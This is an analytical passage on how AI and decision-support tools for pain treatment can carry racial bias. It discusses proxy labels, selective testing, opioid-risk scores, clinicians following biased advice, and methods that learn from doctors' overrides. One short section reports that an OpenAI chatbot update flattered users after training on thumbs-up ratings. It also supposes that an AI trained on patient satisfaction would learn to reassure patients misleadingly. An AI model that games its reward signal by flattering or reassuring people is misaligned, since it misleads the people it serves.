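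A heat map of the parts of the image that most affected the prediction highlighted the joint, but this was a weaker check. The bean-predicting network also had heat maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes as spurious.

None of these checks fully protects the 43% figure. In the researchers' method, the part of the racial gap that the score accounts for is

(pain per point of score, within each racial group) × (difference between the groups' average scores)

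Clues to race in an X-ray could increase the second factor without revealing anything about the joint. If they do, and the first factor comes from real damage, the product will overestimate how much of the gap that damage explains. Networks can identify Black patients from hand and chest X-rays, so this is a realistic worry for knees.

The best reply is that the network trained without Black patients, which had no chance to learn that Black patients report more pain, still accounted for about 21% of the gap. The rise to 44% when Black patients were included is harder to interpret. The researchers think the network learned from a wider variety of knees, but it may also have learned to use clues to race. The knee probably contributes more to the gap than the radiologist's grade suggests, but its contribution could be well below 43%.

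For about a fifth of the observations, radiologists had also scored an MRI, which shows soft tissue that X-rays don't. Those scores accounted for only 2% of the racial gap, while the network's score, from the X-ray alone, accounted for 52%. Perhaps the radiologists' scoring systems leave out the same damage in both kinds of image, but nobody has identified what it is.

Testing the network on ordinary X-rays from unrelated hospitals would help. Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues (2026), in *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, reviewed 33 studies on predicting how the disease develops, 32 of which trained models on this collection. They don't consider a held-out site from the collection truly independent, because all the sites followed the same imaging protocols. Models tested on outside data had a median AUC of 0.75, compared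 with 0.81 on the original data.

Only an experiment could settle whether the pain comes from the knee. Doctors could inject local anesthetic into knees that have a high score from the network but a low grade from the radiologist. If the pain comes from the joint, it should fade for a few hours. Even a good prediction of how much pain someone has doesn't show how much of it surgery would remove, so a trial could then randomly assign such patients to surgery or other care and compare their pain a year later.

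Doctors should also be careful about using the score to decide which patients to believe, because it accounts for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologist's grade. If a patient reports severe pain and the network predicts little, the prediction usually leaves out something that contributes to the pain.

### When the recorded outcome carries the bias

The knee researchers could train their model on reported pain because the project had asked every participant about it. Hospitals usually have to use whatever their records contain, and a poorly chosen measure can bring back the bias that an outcome-based target was meant to remove.

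In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, who also worked on the knee study, and three other researchers examined commercial software that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the score where the hospital they studied automatically enrolled patients in its extra-care program, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

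Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that score. The researchers calculated that this would rise to 46.5% if Black and White patients had to be equally sick to qualify. They also trained their own models on the same data, changing only what the models learned to predict. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the models predicted cost and 26.7% Black when they predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

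Cost would be an equally poor label for pain, since a patient whom doctors refuse to treat costs little. Surgery has the same problem, because whether someone has a knee replacement depends on insurance, access to care and race as well as on the knee. Among the models that Gillani and colleagues reviewed, those that predicted knee replacement had the highest median AUC, at 0.87, so a developer who picked the outcome that models predict best might choose the one most affected by unequal treatment. Only three of the 33 studies predicted whether pain would get worse.

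Records of opioid misuse could mislead a model too. Suppose that 4% of Black patients and 4% of White patients misuse their pills, but doctors check half of the Black patients and only a quarter of the White patients. The records would show misuse in 2% of Black patients and 1% of White patients. A model trained on them would rate Black patients as twice as risky and, like doctor C in the earlier example, would withhold opioids from them. Its predictions would also look accurate when tested against the same hospital's records.

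A patient's own pain score is a better label than any of these, but it is still a proxy. Two patients in the same pain may report a 6 and an 8, and a patient who expects the doctor to doubt them may exaggerate or say little. Developers can avoid some of these problems by measuring how much each patient's score changes after treatment.

### Patients whose outcomes nobody recorded

Some outcomes are missing because clinicians chose not to test or treat the patient, which makes the labels selective. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, compare this to lending, where a bank never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

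Selective labels can reverse what a model learns. Suppose 2,000 people come to a hospital with chest pain. Half have an abnormal electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and 300 of those have a blocked artery. Of the 1,000 with a normal ECG, 100 have a blocked artery. Doctors test everyone with an abnormal ECG for a blockage, but they test people with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as the way they describe the pain. Among those with a normal ECG, they test 90 of the 100 who have a blockage and 90 of the 900 who don't.

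| ECG | Patients | Have a blockage | Tested | Have a blockage, among those tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 1,000 | 30% | 1,000 | 30% |
| Normal | 1,000 | 10% | 180 | 50% |

A model trained only on the tested patients' ECGs will learn that a normal ECG indicates more danger than an abnormal one. That is true of the tested patients but not of people who have just arrived. This error arises because the doctors, who did their jobs well, used information that the model doesn't have.

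Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found signs of this in real data. They trained three models on ECGs from emergency patients who later had catheterization, in which doctors examine the heart's arteries through a thin tube. The models predicted which of these patients would have an artery reopened or bypassed within 10 days, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 visits by patients whom doctors had not tested. Nobody knew which of these patients had blocked arteries, so the researchers looked at who died or had another serious heart problem within 30 days. The AUCs were 0.38 to 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

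Some of that drop may come from the change of outcome, since people can die within 30 days for reasons unrelated to a blocked artery. But ECGs did help predict the second outcome. A model trained to recognize fully blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, predicted it with an AUC of 0.71 in the same untested patients.

A model trained to recognize unstable angina, which may not show on an ECG, did worst, with an AUC of 0.31. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth it scored lowest had a serious heart problem or died, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to selective testing, but a simpler explanation could be the model's training data, which came from a Chinese hospital and counted everyone who had had a heart attack as not having unstable angina. The model could have learned to treat signs of a heart attack as evidence against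 unstable angina, which would give the sickest patients the lowest scores. The three models trained on catheterized patients are better evidence of the problem with selective testing.

Statistical corrections exist, but they need information that hospitals often lack. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, giving more weight to the kinds of ECG that doctors rarely followed up with testing did not fix the reversal. Weighting by the true chance of being tested did fix it, but that calculation used clinical signs that were not among the model's inputs. The correction that Ulichney and Coston propose assumes that the records include everything relevant to why doctors tested some patients and not others. They acknowledge that nobody can check this directly from the data.

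Their method also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of being tested or, for pain relief, treated. The four doctors from the earlier example gave opioids to White patients with a pain score of 6 or more but to Black patients only at 8 or more, so their records contain no Black patient who had a score of 6 or 7 and took an opioid. A system that learned from outcomes would have to assume that Black patients with those scores respond like White patients, or like Black patients in worse pain. Developers could ask experts to guess the missing outcomes, but the guesses might contain the bias the developers were trying to avoid.

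An outcome-based system depends on variation in treatment, so inconsistency among doctors is useful. If one doctor gives an opioid to a Black patient with a pain score of 7 and a second doctor doesn't give one to another Black patient with the same score, developers can compare how the two patients fare. Averaging doctors' judgments discards this variation. A randomized trial creates it deliberately and also makes the treated and untreated groups comparable.

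Even a simple pain score is often missing from ordinary records. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues excluded 13,523 of their 33,553 patients from the grouping because they had no knee pain score recorded within 90 days of the X-ray. The Osteoarthritis Initiative largely avoided this problem by X-raying and questioning participants on a fixed schedule, regardless of their doctors' judgment. A hospital could do something similar by asking every patient about pain an hour after the treatment decision, including those who received no treatment.

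### Paying hospitals for satisfied patients

Measuring an outcome for research is safer than rewarding people for it. In 2012, Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, began adjusting hospitals' payments based partly on a survey of their patients. In two of the questions, patients reported how often the hospital controlled their pain well and how often staff did everything they could to help with it.

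Hospitals had little money at stake. By 2017, Medicare was adjusting 2% of a hospital's basic payments. Patients' experience determined a quarter of that, and the pain questions made up about a tenth of the experience score. The pain questions therefore affected about 0.05% of basic payments, or $50,000 for a hospital with $100 million in such payments. But some hospitals used patients' survey results to judge individual doctors, who may have felt more pressure than the payments alone would create. In a survey of 155 physicians published in 2014, almost half said pressure for better satisfaction scores encouraged inappropriate care, including unnecessary opioids and antibiotics.

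As overdose deaths rose, critics argued that Medicare was paying hospitals to prescribe opioids. Medicare officials replied that they had no evidence that prescribing fewer opioids lowered a hospital's scores. They still decided in 2016 to take the pain questions out of the payment formula, to remove any financial pressure to prescribe. They replaced the questions with ones about whether staff had talked to patients about pain, then dropped those too in 2019.

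The evidence on whether the questions increased prescribing is mixed. In 2016, Anupam Jena, Dana Goldman and Pinar Karaca-Mandic reported that hospitals where more patients said their pain was always well controlled also started slightly more Medicare patients on opioids. A 2017 study of surgical patients in Michigan found no link between hospitals' opioid prescribing and their pain scores. Neither result shows whether the payments changed what doctors did. Doctors may have prescribed more because they believed it would raise their scores, even if it didn't.

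An AI system trained to raise the same scores would probably respond differently from a doctor. A conscientious doctor might ignore an incentive of 0.05%, but an AI trained only on satisfaction would have no competing goal. If opioids didn't make patients happier, it wouldn't learn to recommend them. But it could learn to do anything else that raised the scores, such as reassuring patients that nothing more could have helped.

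Something similar has happened with chatbots. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI concluded that one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Relief today or addiction next year

Developers also have to decide when to measure the outcome. A system judged by pain after an hour would favor strong, fast-acting drugs. If it were judged only by addiction after a year, it would never recommend an opioid.

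Outcome data sometimes make the choice of treatment easy. In an Australian trial published in 2023, researchers randomly gave 347 people with recent back or neck pain either an opioid or a placebo. After six weeks, the opioid group had no less pain. After a year, about 20% of the opioid group showed signs of being at risk of opioid misuse, compared with 10% of the placebo group. Whatever weight a developer gives to relief and to misuse, these results count against the opioid for such patients. Guidelines had allowed opioids when other treatments failed, so outcome data could correct a professional norm here.

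With other patients, the two goals do conflict. In 2017, Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena compared emergency doctors who worked at the same hospitals but prescribed opioids at very different rates. Patients rarely choose their emergency doctor, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment. Low prescribers gave opioids to 7.3% of their older patients, and high prescribers to 24.1%. Over the next year, 1.16% of all the low prescribers' patients became long-term users, compared with 1.51% of the high prescribers'. Per 1,000 patients, that is 168 more prescriptions and 3.5 more long-term users, or about one more long-term user for every 48 extra prescriptions.

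Suppose each of those 48 people gets 2 points more relief from the opioid than from another drug, for three days. Together they gain 288 point-days of relief (48 × 2 × 3), the same as sparing one person 2 points of pain for 144 days. Prescribing to all of them is worthwhile if one case of long-term use does less harm than 144 days of that extra pain. Someone who has lost a relative to an overdose would probably say it does far more. A doctor might answer that long-term use isn't the same as addiction, and that some long-term users have lasting pain that the drug relieves.

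Better data would improve the estimate of one in 48 and show how much relief people get and how many long-term users come to harm. Refusing an opioid may also carry risks, if patients with unmet preferences are more likely to misuse opioids later. But a developer can't determine from data alone how many days of relief are worth one addiction. The developer sets that trade-off by choosing which outcome to measure and when, even if nobody writes it down.

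The right trade-off between pain relief and harm also varies between patients. Someone with terminal cancer has little reason to worry about addiction next year, while someone who has recovered from an addiction may prefer to put up with more pain. A single reward formula for everyone would not account for this. A system could instead estimate the likely relief and harm separately and show both to the doctor and patient, who would weigh them. Developers would still have to choose which harms to estimate and how far ahead to look.

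## Does decision support narrow the gap once clinicians use it?

A system can give good advice about pain without changing treatment, because a doctor still has to accept the advice and a nurse has to give the drug. Researchers therefore have to compare the treatment patients receive with and without the system. Most of these comparisons have tested checklists and protocols rather than AI, and some of the best results are for treatments other than painkillers.

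### A mandatory checklist for blood clots

Hospital patients can develop dangerous blood clots, which doctors try to prevent with drugs or compression devices. In 2005, an audit at Johns Hopkins Hospital found that only 33% of surgical patients had prescriptions that followed the guidelines. The hospital later required doctors to use a computer tool that recommends a treatment after they complete checklists of risk factors for clots and reasons to avoid the drugs. The team that built the tool based its recommendations on an ideal standard of care, starting from a national guideline and working out the details with doctors in each specialty.

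*Eliminating healthcare disparities via mandatory clinical decision support* (Lau, Haider and colleagues, 2015) compared prescriptions for 1,599 trauma patients and 1,942 medical patients before and after the tool was introduced.

| Patients prescribed appropriate clot prevention | Black, before | White, before | Black, after | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 70.1% | 56.6% | 84.5% | 85.5% |
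| Medical | 69.5% | 61.7% | 91.8% | 88.0% |

At the hospital studied in *Using electronic health record system triggers to target delivery* (Owodunni, Haut and colleagues, 2020), white patients had received worse care than Black patients, so building in a correction for Black patients would have widened the gap. The hospital hadn't been trying to close a racial gap, and the paper describes the result as an unintended "halo effect" of improving everyone's care.

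The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. The benefit to patients' health is also less clear than the change in prescribing. *The Johns Hopkins Venous Thromboembolism Collaborative* (2016), the team's own account, reports that the share of trauma patients with preventable harm from clots fell from 1% to 0.17%. The team counted a clot as preventable only if the patient's prescription had been inadequate, so this figure would fall as prescriptions improved even if just as many patients had clots. The overall drop in clots with symptoms among trauma patients was not statistically significant.

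Some doctors didn't follow the tool even though it was mandatory. Of 75 trainee doctors on the trauma service, 42 ordered appropriate prevention for all their patients and seven did so for none. Patients also missed about 12% of more than 100,000 prescribed doses, most often because they or their families refused, and some nurses had presented the injections as optional. How often patients received their doses also differed by race. The hospital then sent a nurse educator to talk to patients who had missed a dose. Owodunni and colleagues report that on the wards that did this, missed doses fell from 7.4% to 4.9% for Black patients and from 10.6% to 6.2% for White patients, with little change on other wards.

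Similar tools have worked outside pain treatment. *Mitigation of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Chlamydia and Gonorrhea Testing* reports that, among 94,743 adolescents in emergency care, racial and ethnic differences in testing disappeared when software prompted staff to offer everyone a test. Wong, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Elimination of a Threefold Racial Disparity in Aspirin Recommendation*, describe a tool that prompts doctors to recommend aspirin to pregnant patients at risk of dangerously high blood pressure, a recommendation that Black patients had missed out on most. The before and after periods were four years apart, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement.

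### Standard orders for pain after a cesarean

Standard orders have been less successful for pain. At one hospital, White patients got more pain assessments, anti-inflammatory drugs and opioids after cesareans than Black and Hispanic patients, who reported higher pain scores. In October 2016, the hospital's anesthesiology team began entering the same set of pain orders for everyone, replacing the personalized sets that trainee doctors had usually used. *Standardized Order Sets Do Not Eliminate Racial or Ethnic Inequities* reports that the inequities remained.

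Sibbald, Godecker and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing post‐cesarean analgesia regimens is insufficient at decreasing racial disparities*, studied 2,009 patients before and after another hospital introduced a standard protocol in 2018. They expected the protocol to narrow the gap, but it did not narrow it enough.

Both protocols, like the clot tool, targeted an idealized norm, so the type of target can't explain the difference. The difference more likely comes from what happens after the doctor signs the order. Pain orders often allow some doses only if the patient reports enough pain, which depends on a nurse asking. If nurses ask White patients more often, identical orders will still lead to different treatment. The 2016 protocol was also meant to reduce opioid use, and a hospital can do that without treating its patients more equally.

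### Doses that worked last time

People with sickle cell disease have episodes of severe pain when misshapen blood cells block small vessels. Emergency staff often suspect them of seeking drugs, and most American patients are Black. US guidelines recommend two ways to choose their opioid dose. A doctor can calculate it from body weight or follow a plan that a sickle cell specialist has written for that patient. The weight-based calculation is an idealized norm in its simplest form. To write the plan, the specialist typically asks the patient which drug and dose worked before and checks the records. The plan is close to an outcome-based target because it is based on the patient's own past results.

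In *A randomized controlled trial comparing two vaso‐occlusive episode (VOE) protocols*, Tanabe, Silva and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 52 adults at two emergency departments to individual plans or weight-based doses. Pain fell by 16.6 points more on a 100-point scale with individual plans. Nausea or vomiting occurred in 26% of visits with individual plans and 59% with weight-based doses. But the confidence interval for pain (11.3 to 21.9) is too narrow to fit the reported P value of 0.03, so the size of the benefit is less certain than the interval suggests.

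A larger trial didn't confirm this finding. Tanabe, Ibemere and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of the effect of patient-specific versus weight-based protocols*, planned to enroll 230 patients at six emergency departments, but COVID-19 stopped enrollment at 104. Pain fell by about 27 points in both groups, with no significant difference between them, although patients with patient-specific protocols went home sooner. Perhaps following any sensible protocol promptly matters more than which protocol it is. *Opioid Timeliness in the Emergency Department and Hospitalizations* links early first and second doses to fewer hospital admissions among 2,538 children with sickle cell pain, though that study was observational.

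Siewny, King and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of an individualized pain plan to treat sickle cell disease*, made individualized pain plans visible to both doctors and patients at eight hospitals. The 153 patients' ratings of their care did not change significantly, including their ratings of whether staff believed the patients had very bad pain. Six of the eight hospitals already had such plans for most of their patients, so there may have been little left to gain. Of the doctors and other clinicians, 97.6% said they had ordered the recommended drug. At least in this setting, clinicians will act on a written plan that supports a patient's request for a strong opioid.

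None of these three sickle cell studies compared racial groups. They can show whether a protocol relieves pain in patients whom staff often distrust, but not whether it narrows the gap with other patients.

### Telling doctors more about each patient

If doctors prescribe fewer opioids to Black patients because they lack information about those patients, a hospital could solve the problem by providing it. Economists call it statistical discrimination when people lack better information about an individual and rely on beliefs about the person's group. If those beliefs are false, accurate information should reduce the harm.

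Engel-Rebitzer, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Preference and Risk Assessment in Opioid Prescribing Disparities*, tested this with data from a randomized trial at four academic medical centers, which Nguemeni Tiako and colleagues later used to study misuse. The patients had kidney stones or back or neck pain. For about two-thirds of them, the doctor received a form showing which treatment the patient preferred and the patient's score on the Opioid Risk Tool, a short questionnaire about the risk of misuse. The form made no recommendations, so it did not steer doctors toward any goal beyond those they already had.

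About three-quarters of the 1,012 patients in the analysis had low risk scores, and Black and White patients did not differ significantly in risk or preference. Yet 33.7% of White patients went home with an opioid prescription, compared with 12.2% of Black patients.

| Patients prescribed an opioid | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who wanted one | 20.7% | 47.2% |
| Among those who did not | 7.1% | 25.2% |

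A White patient who didn't want an opioid was more likely to get one than a Black patient who wanted one. Treatment matched the patient's preference at similar rates, 64.1% for White patients and 65.6% for Black patients, so Engel-Rebitzer and colleagues would have missed the problem if they had measured only those rates. When treatment didn't match, Black patients mostly went without opioids they wanted, while many White patients got opioids they didn't want.

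After adjustment for reported pain, risk score and other differences, Black patients' odds of a prescription were 0.42 times White patients' odds. Adjusting for the hospital as well raised the ratio to 0.59, so part of the gap came from differences between hospitals.

The forms did not significantly change the gap. Among patients who didn't want opioids, a racial difference appeared only when doctors had the form. Engel-Rebitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors may have been more willing to act on a low risk score if the patient was White.

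In the earlier example of four doctors with identical records, doctor C overestimates Black patients' addiction risk and doctor D underestimates White patients'. Accurate risk scores should have helped both, so the result is evidence against most doctors being like C or D. It doesn't rule out doctor A, who cares less about Black patients' relief, or doctor B, who underestimates their pain. The form wouldn't have helped doctor B because it didn't cover the patient's pain level.

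But the researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, and with only 341 patients in the control group, it could easily have missed a partial narrowing. A few doctors may have seen the form only after writing the prescription, and others may have made up their minds early in the visit. Doctor C might also distrust a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. So the trial shows that giving doctors information wasn't enough here, but it doesn't show that false beliefs about risk play no part.

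Few researchers have tried anything else, and the review *Strategies to Improve Care in the Emergency Department* describes this as its only study aimed at disparities in opioid prescribing. A much larger trial, planned to include 22,032 participants according to MediFind's *PAINED*, was due to finish in August 2026. Clinicians first receive monthly "Equity Report Cards" that break down their department's results by race and ethnicity, then decision support during visits for possible appendicitis or a broken long bone. The main measure is the percentage of patients whose pain falls, according to trials.co. That is a better choice than counting painkillers, because Black children with fractures in Boston were more likely to get a painkiller but less likely to get an opioid. If pain relief improves, though, it may be hard to tell whether the report cards or the decision support caused the improvement.

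### When a score contradicts the patient

Many American doctors already see automated opioid-risk scores. States keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs. NarxCare, software from Bamboo Health, turns a patient's record in these databases into scores from 000 to 999 for opioids, sedatives and stimulants. The scores rise with the number of prescribers and pharmacies, the doses, and how much the prescriptions overlap. A separate score estimates the risk of a fatal overdose. The full formulas are proprietary, and the company says the scores should support a doctor's judgment rather than replace it.

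The overdose score has an outcome-based target, but that target counts only harm from opioids, not relief. A high score is therefore a reason to refuse treatment, while even the lowest score isn't a reason to give it. The other scores are based on what doctors prescribed, which makes them proxies for risk. Someone who sees four specialists for a complicated illness can get a similar score to someone who visits four doctors to collect pills.

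Evidence that the scores work is limited. In 2021, Gerald Cochran and colleagues compared NarxCare's opioid scores with a World Health Organization questionnaire on drug use, completed by about 1,500 pharmacy patients. They found that the scores could help pick out patients who needed a closer look, which gives some support for using them as a first screen. But a comparison with a questionnaire can't show whether the scores predict overdoses, or whether patients do better when doctors see the scores. The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva argued in 2022 that such scores lacked proper outside validation and could disadvantage women, racial minorities and people with complex conditions.

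In 2021, the journalist Maia Szalavitz described in *Wired* a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease. A hospital stopped treating her pain with opioids and her doctor dropped her as a patient, apparently because of her score. She worked out that the database had included her dogs' prescriptions.

The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi uses NarxCare to argue that automated scores can cause testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. A patient says that she is in pain and has never misused her pills. The doctor sees a high score, treats it as more objective than her account, and takes her protests as further evidence of drug-seeking. She can't easily challenge the score because neither she nor the doctor can inspect the formula behind it.

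Doctors disbelieved patients long before they had scores, and a low score might protect a patient whom the doctor would otherwise distrust. The information trial is discouraging on this point, although its risk scores came from a different tool. Most of the scores were low, but Black patients who wanted opioids still usually did not receive them. If a high score counts against patients and a low one does little to help them, scores will reduce pain relief overall. The sickle cell plans are a better model in this respect, because they put a specialist's authority behind what the patient says has worked.

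### Clinicians follow bad advice too

Hammaad Adam, who led the study of race in nursing notes, also tested how the wording of biased advice affects people. In a 2022 experiment, Adam and colleagues asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency and decide whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers varied the man's race and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. Without AI advice, neither detail significantly affected people's decisions.

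Some participants then saw advice from a model that the researchers had biased against Black and Muslim men. When the advice was an instruction, such as to call the police, participants followed it and their decisions became biased. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed about as fair as before. Clinicians were no better than other people at resisting the biased instructions.

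A pain tool could likewise either tell the doctor to prescribe a drug or just describe the patient's pain and risk. If the model may be biased, describing seems safer for doctors who are fair to begin with, as the experiment's participants were, because they can ignore the model and still decide fairly. Doctors who already treat Black patients' pain differently would be left with their own bias. The forms in the information trial were descriptive and didn't close the gap, while the Johns Hopkins tool recommended a specific treatment and did. These were different treatments in different hospitals, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, advice strong enough to correct doctors' bias could probably also mislead them when the model is wrong.

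A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gives little reason to expect that explanations will help doctors reject bad AI advice. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or older, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The loss was still 9.1 points when clinicians also saw the explanatory images, even though these highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. The difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant.

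When predictions came without explanations, a biased one did nearly four times as much harm as a standard one did good. If those averages held in practice, the advice would do more harm than good once about one prediction in five was biased in this way. Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might reduce the harm, though the experiment didn't test that.

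Good advice can also help without adding to bias. In a trial published in 2025, Ethan Goh and colleagues showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, who was either a White man or a Black woman. The physicians answered questions about what to do, then could revise their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, so the gap between the two groups barely changed. With only about 25 physicians per patient, the trial could have missed a modest racial effect. It also tested diagnosis and triage rather than decisions about how much pain relief to give.

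### What American hospitals have to check

A 2024 US rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health care organizations that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools," which include both AI and paper checklists. Starting in May 2025, these organizations had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider rule's protections for gender identity, but not those for race.

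The duty to look for risky tools depends on their inputs, so it suits tools like the old kidney formula, which used race as an input. A model that imitates a hospital's prescriptions might infer a patient's race from the notes without being given it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that model, but a hospital that checked only its tools' lists of inputs would have no reason to examine it.

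## Can the three targets correct one another?

Doctors' decisions, professional norms and patient outcomes have different weaknesses, so developers might use one to catch errors in another. This works only if their errors don't run in the same direction. If doctors overestimate Black patients' addiction risk, and the hospital also checks Black patients for misuse more often, its outcome records will seem to confirm the doctors' mistake. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine expert judgment with outcomes, and each relies on an assumption about when experts are right.

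### Copying experts where they agree

In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest learning from experts where they agree with one another and from outcomes everywhere else. Usually only one expert handles each case, so nobody can observe agreement directly. The method estimates it instead:

1. Train a model on past decisions to predict what an expert would decide in each case.
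2. Pick out the cases where the model is nearly certain of the decision.
3. For each of these, estimate how the prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted for slightly more. If many experts push the prediction the same way, assume that they agree. If it depends mostly on one expert who handled most of the similar cases, don't.
4. Train a second model, using the expert's decision as the label where experts seem to agree and the observed outcome elsewhere.

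De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on data from a child-maltreatment hotline. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, with advice from a model that predicts whether the child will later be removed from home. That outcome misses some children who were in danger. If an investigation leads to help for the family and the child stays at home, the data record the case as low-risk. The researchers found high-risk cases that the call workers had recognized but the outcome label did not fully capture, and a model combining outcomes with the workers' decisions identified more of them. The version published in *Management Science* adds simulations in a clinical setting and reports that the combination predicted better than outcomes or expert decisions alone.

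The method assumes that experts who agree are right. Outcomes can't fully confirm this, because the developer consulted experts to capture something the outcomes miss. The assumption is dangerous if doctors share a bias. Suppose every doctor, like doctor B, underestimates Black patients' pain by 2 points and prescribes an opioid if the estimate is 6 or more. As before, the doctors' estimates also contain noise with a standard deviation of 2. The developer counts doctors as agreeing if at least 80% of them would make the same decision, and the model can tell which group a patient belongs to.

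| True pain | White patients given an opioid | Label for White patients | Black patients given an opioid | Label for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | Outcome | 16% | Doctors' refusal |
| 7 | 69% | Outcome | 31% | Outcome |
| 8 | 84% | Doctors' prescription | 50% | Outcome |
| 9 | 93% | Doctors' prescription | 69% | Outcome |

By the doctors' own rule, every patient in this table should get an opioid. The method copies only the doctors' correct decisions about White patients and only their incorrect decisions about Black patients. This would get worse if the doctors were more consistent. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, 84% of doctors would refuse an opioid to a Black patient whose pain is 7, and the method would copy that refusal too.

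Doctors who share a bias can still disagree about who should get opioids. In Chen and colleagues' study of abdominal pain, 45% of women got them, which is far from unanimous. Sixteen of 17 emergency physicians gave opiates more often to White patients with back pain, but those are overall rates, and the physicians may still have disagreed about many individual patients. Where doctors disagree, the method would mostly learn from outcomes, as a developer worried about bias would want. It would help much less against a bias so strong that nearly every doctor makes the same wrong decision.

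Developers can look for warning signs before they train the second model. In the table, every label copied from doctors is a prescription if the patient is White and a refusal if the patient is Black. A pattern like that should make developers suspicious, but they need other evidence, such as the patients' own pain scores, to tell which decisions are wrong.

### Learning from doctors who reject the advice

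Once a hospital uses a decision-support system, it can collect data on whether doctors accept, change or reject each recommendation. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Hospitals usually treat overrides as a failure of the alerts or of the clinicians. The paper proposes treating each one as a preference, much like a rater's choice between two chatbot answers, except that the clinician is treating a real patient and the hospital can observe the outcome.

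An override can mean several things, so one paper divides overrides into five types. Its examples mostly concern heart failure, but the types apply to pain treatment too.

| Type of override | Possible example in pain treatment | What the developer should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient mentions a bad reaction to morphine that isn't in the chart | The information the system receives |
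| Judgment | An experienced doctor with the same information prefers a nerve block | The system's estimate of which treatment is best |
| Workflow | The doctor agrees, but no nurse is free to monitor the patient | Nothing, and the override stays out of the training data |
| Protocol | A hospital rule requires a specialist's approval first | The system's record of local rules |
| Capability | A trainee has never adjusted a morphine dose and chooses a weaker drug | The estimate of the trainee's skill, and perhaps the help on offer |

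The last type is the main reason for the proposal. Singh and colleagues imagine that 35 of 50 primary care clinicians reject a recommended heart drug because they don't feel able to start it safely. A system that counted every override equally would treat the drug as a bad choice and stop recommending it. The same could easily happen with pain relief. None of the residents whom Robert Hoffman questioned gave the morphine dose he considered correct, so their overrides would be poor evidence of the right dose.

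To prevent this, the system gives each clinician a capability score, κ, between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. If a clinician replaces recommendation r with treatment a, the system models the probability of that choice as

σ(β(κ) × [R(a) − R(r)]), where β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

R is the estimated value of a treatment for this patient, and σ converts any number into a probability. Because β rises with κ, the choices of skilled clinicians change the estimates of R more than those of less skilled clinicians.

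It is hard to tell which clinicians are skilled. The system starts with rough guesses about each clinician's capability, based on credentials and experience, then alternates between two steps. It holds R fixed and gives higher capability scores to clinicians whose decisions R predicts well. Then it holds the scores fixed and updates R, giving more weight to clinicians with higher scores.

If most doctors share a bias, these steps can reinforce it. Suppose eight of ten doctors reject an opioid for Black patients with a pain score of 7, and the other two accept it. R comes to reflect the majority, so it predicts the other two doctors' judgments badly, which lowers their capability scores even though they treated these patients correctly. If the scores end up at 0.9 for the eight and 0.3 for the two, with β₀ at 0.2 and β₁ at 0.8, the eight doctors' share of the total weight rises from 80% to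 89%.

Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias and warn that if highly rated clinicians share a bias, the system will adopt it faster than it would if all clinicians were weighted equally. Sorting overrides into the five types doesn't help much here, because doctor B's refusals would probably count as judgment, the type with the most direct effect on R. Clinicians also don't usually say which type an override belongs to, so another model has to infer it.

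Their main safeguard is to check the trained system against patient outcomes it didn't train on. If the treatments it recommends are associated with worse outcomes, developers reject it and start again with stronger assumptions about who is capable. This could correct a shared bias, since the outcomes don't depend on doctors' approval. But doctors may override the advice more often for sicker patients, so developers would need statistical methods to separate the effect of an override from that of the patient's condition. A check on average outcomes could also miss harm to a small group. Singh and colleagues say that patient-reported symptoms are among the outcomes hospitals record least reliably, so the check may be less reliable for pain.

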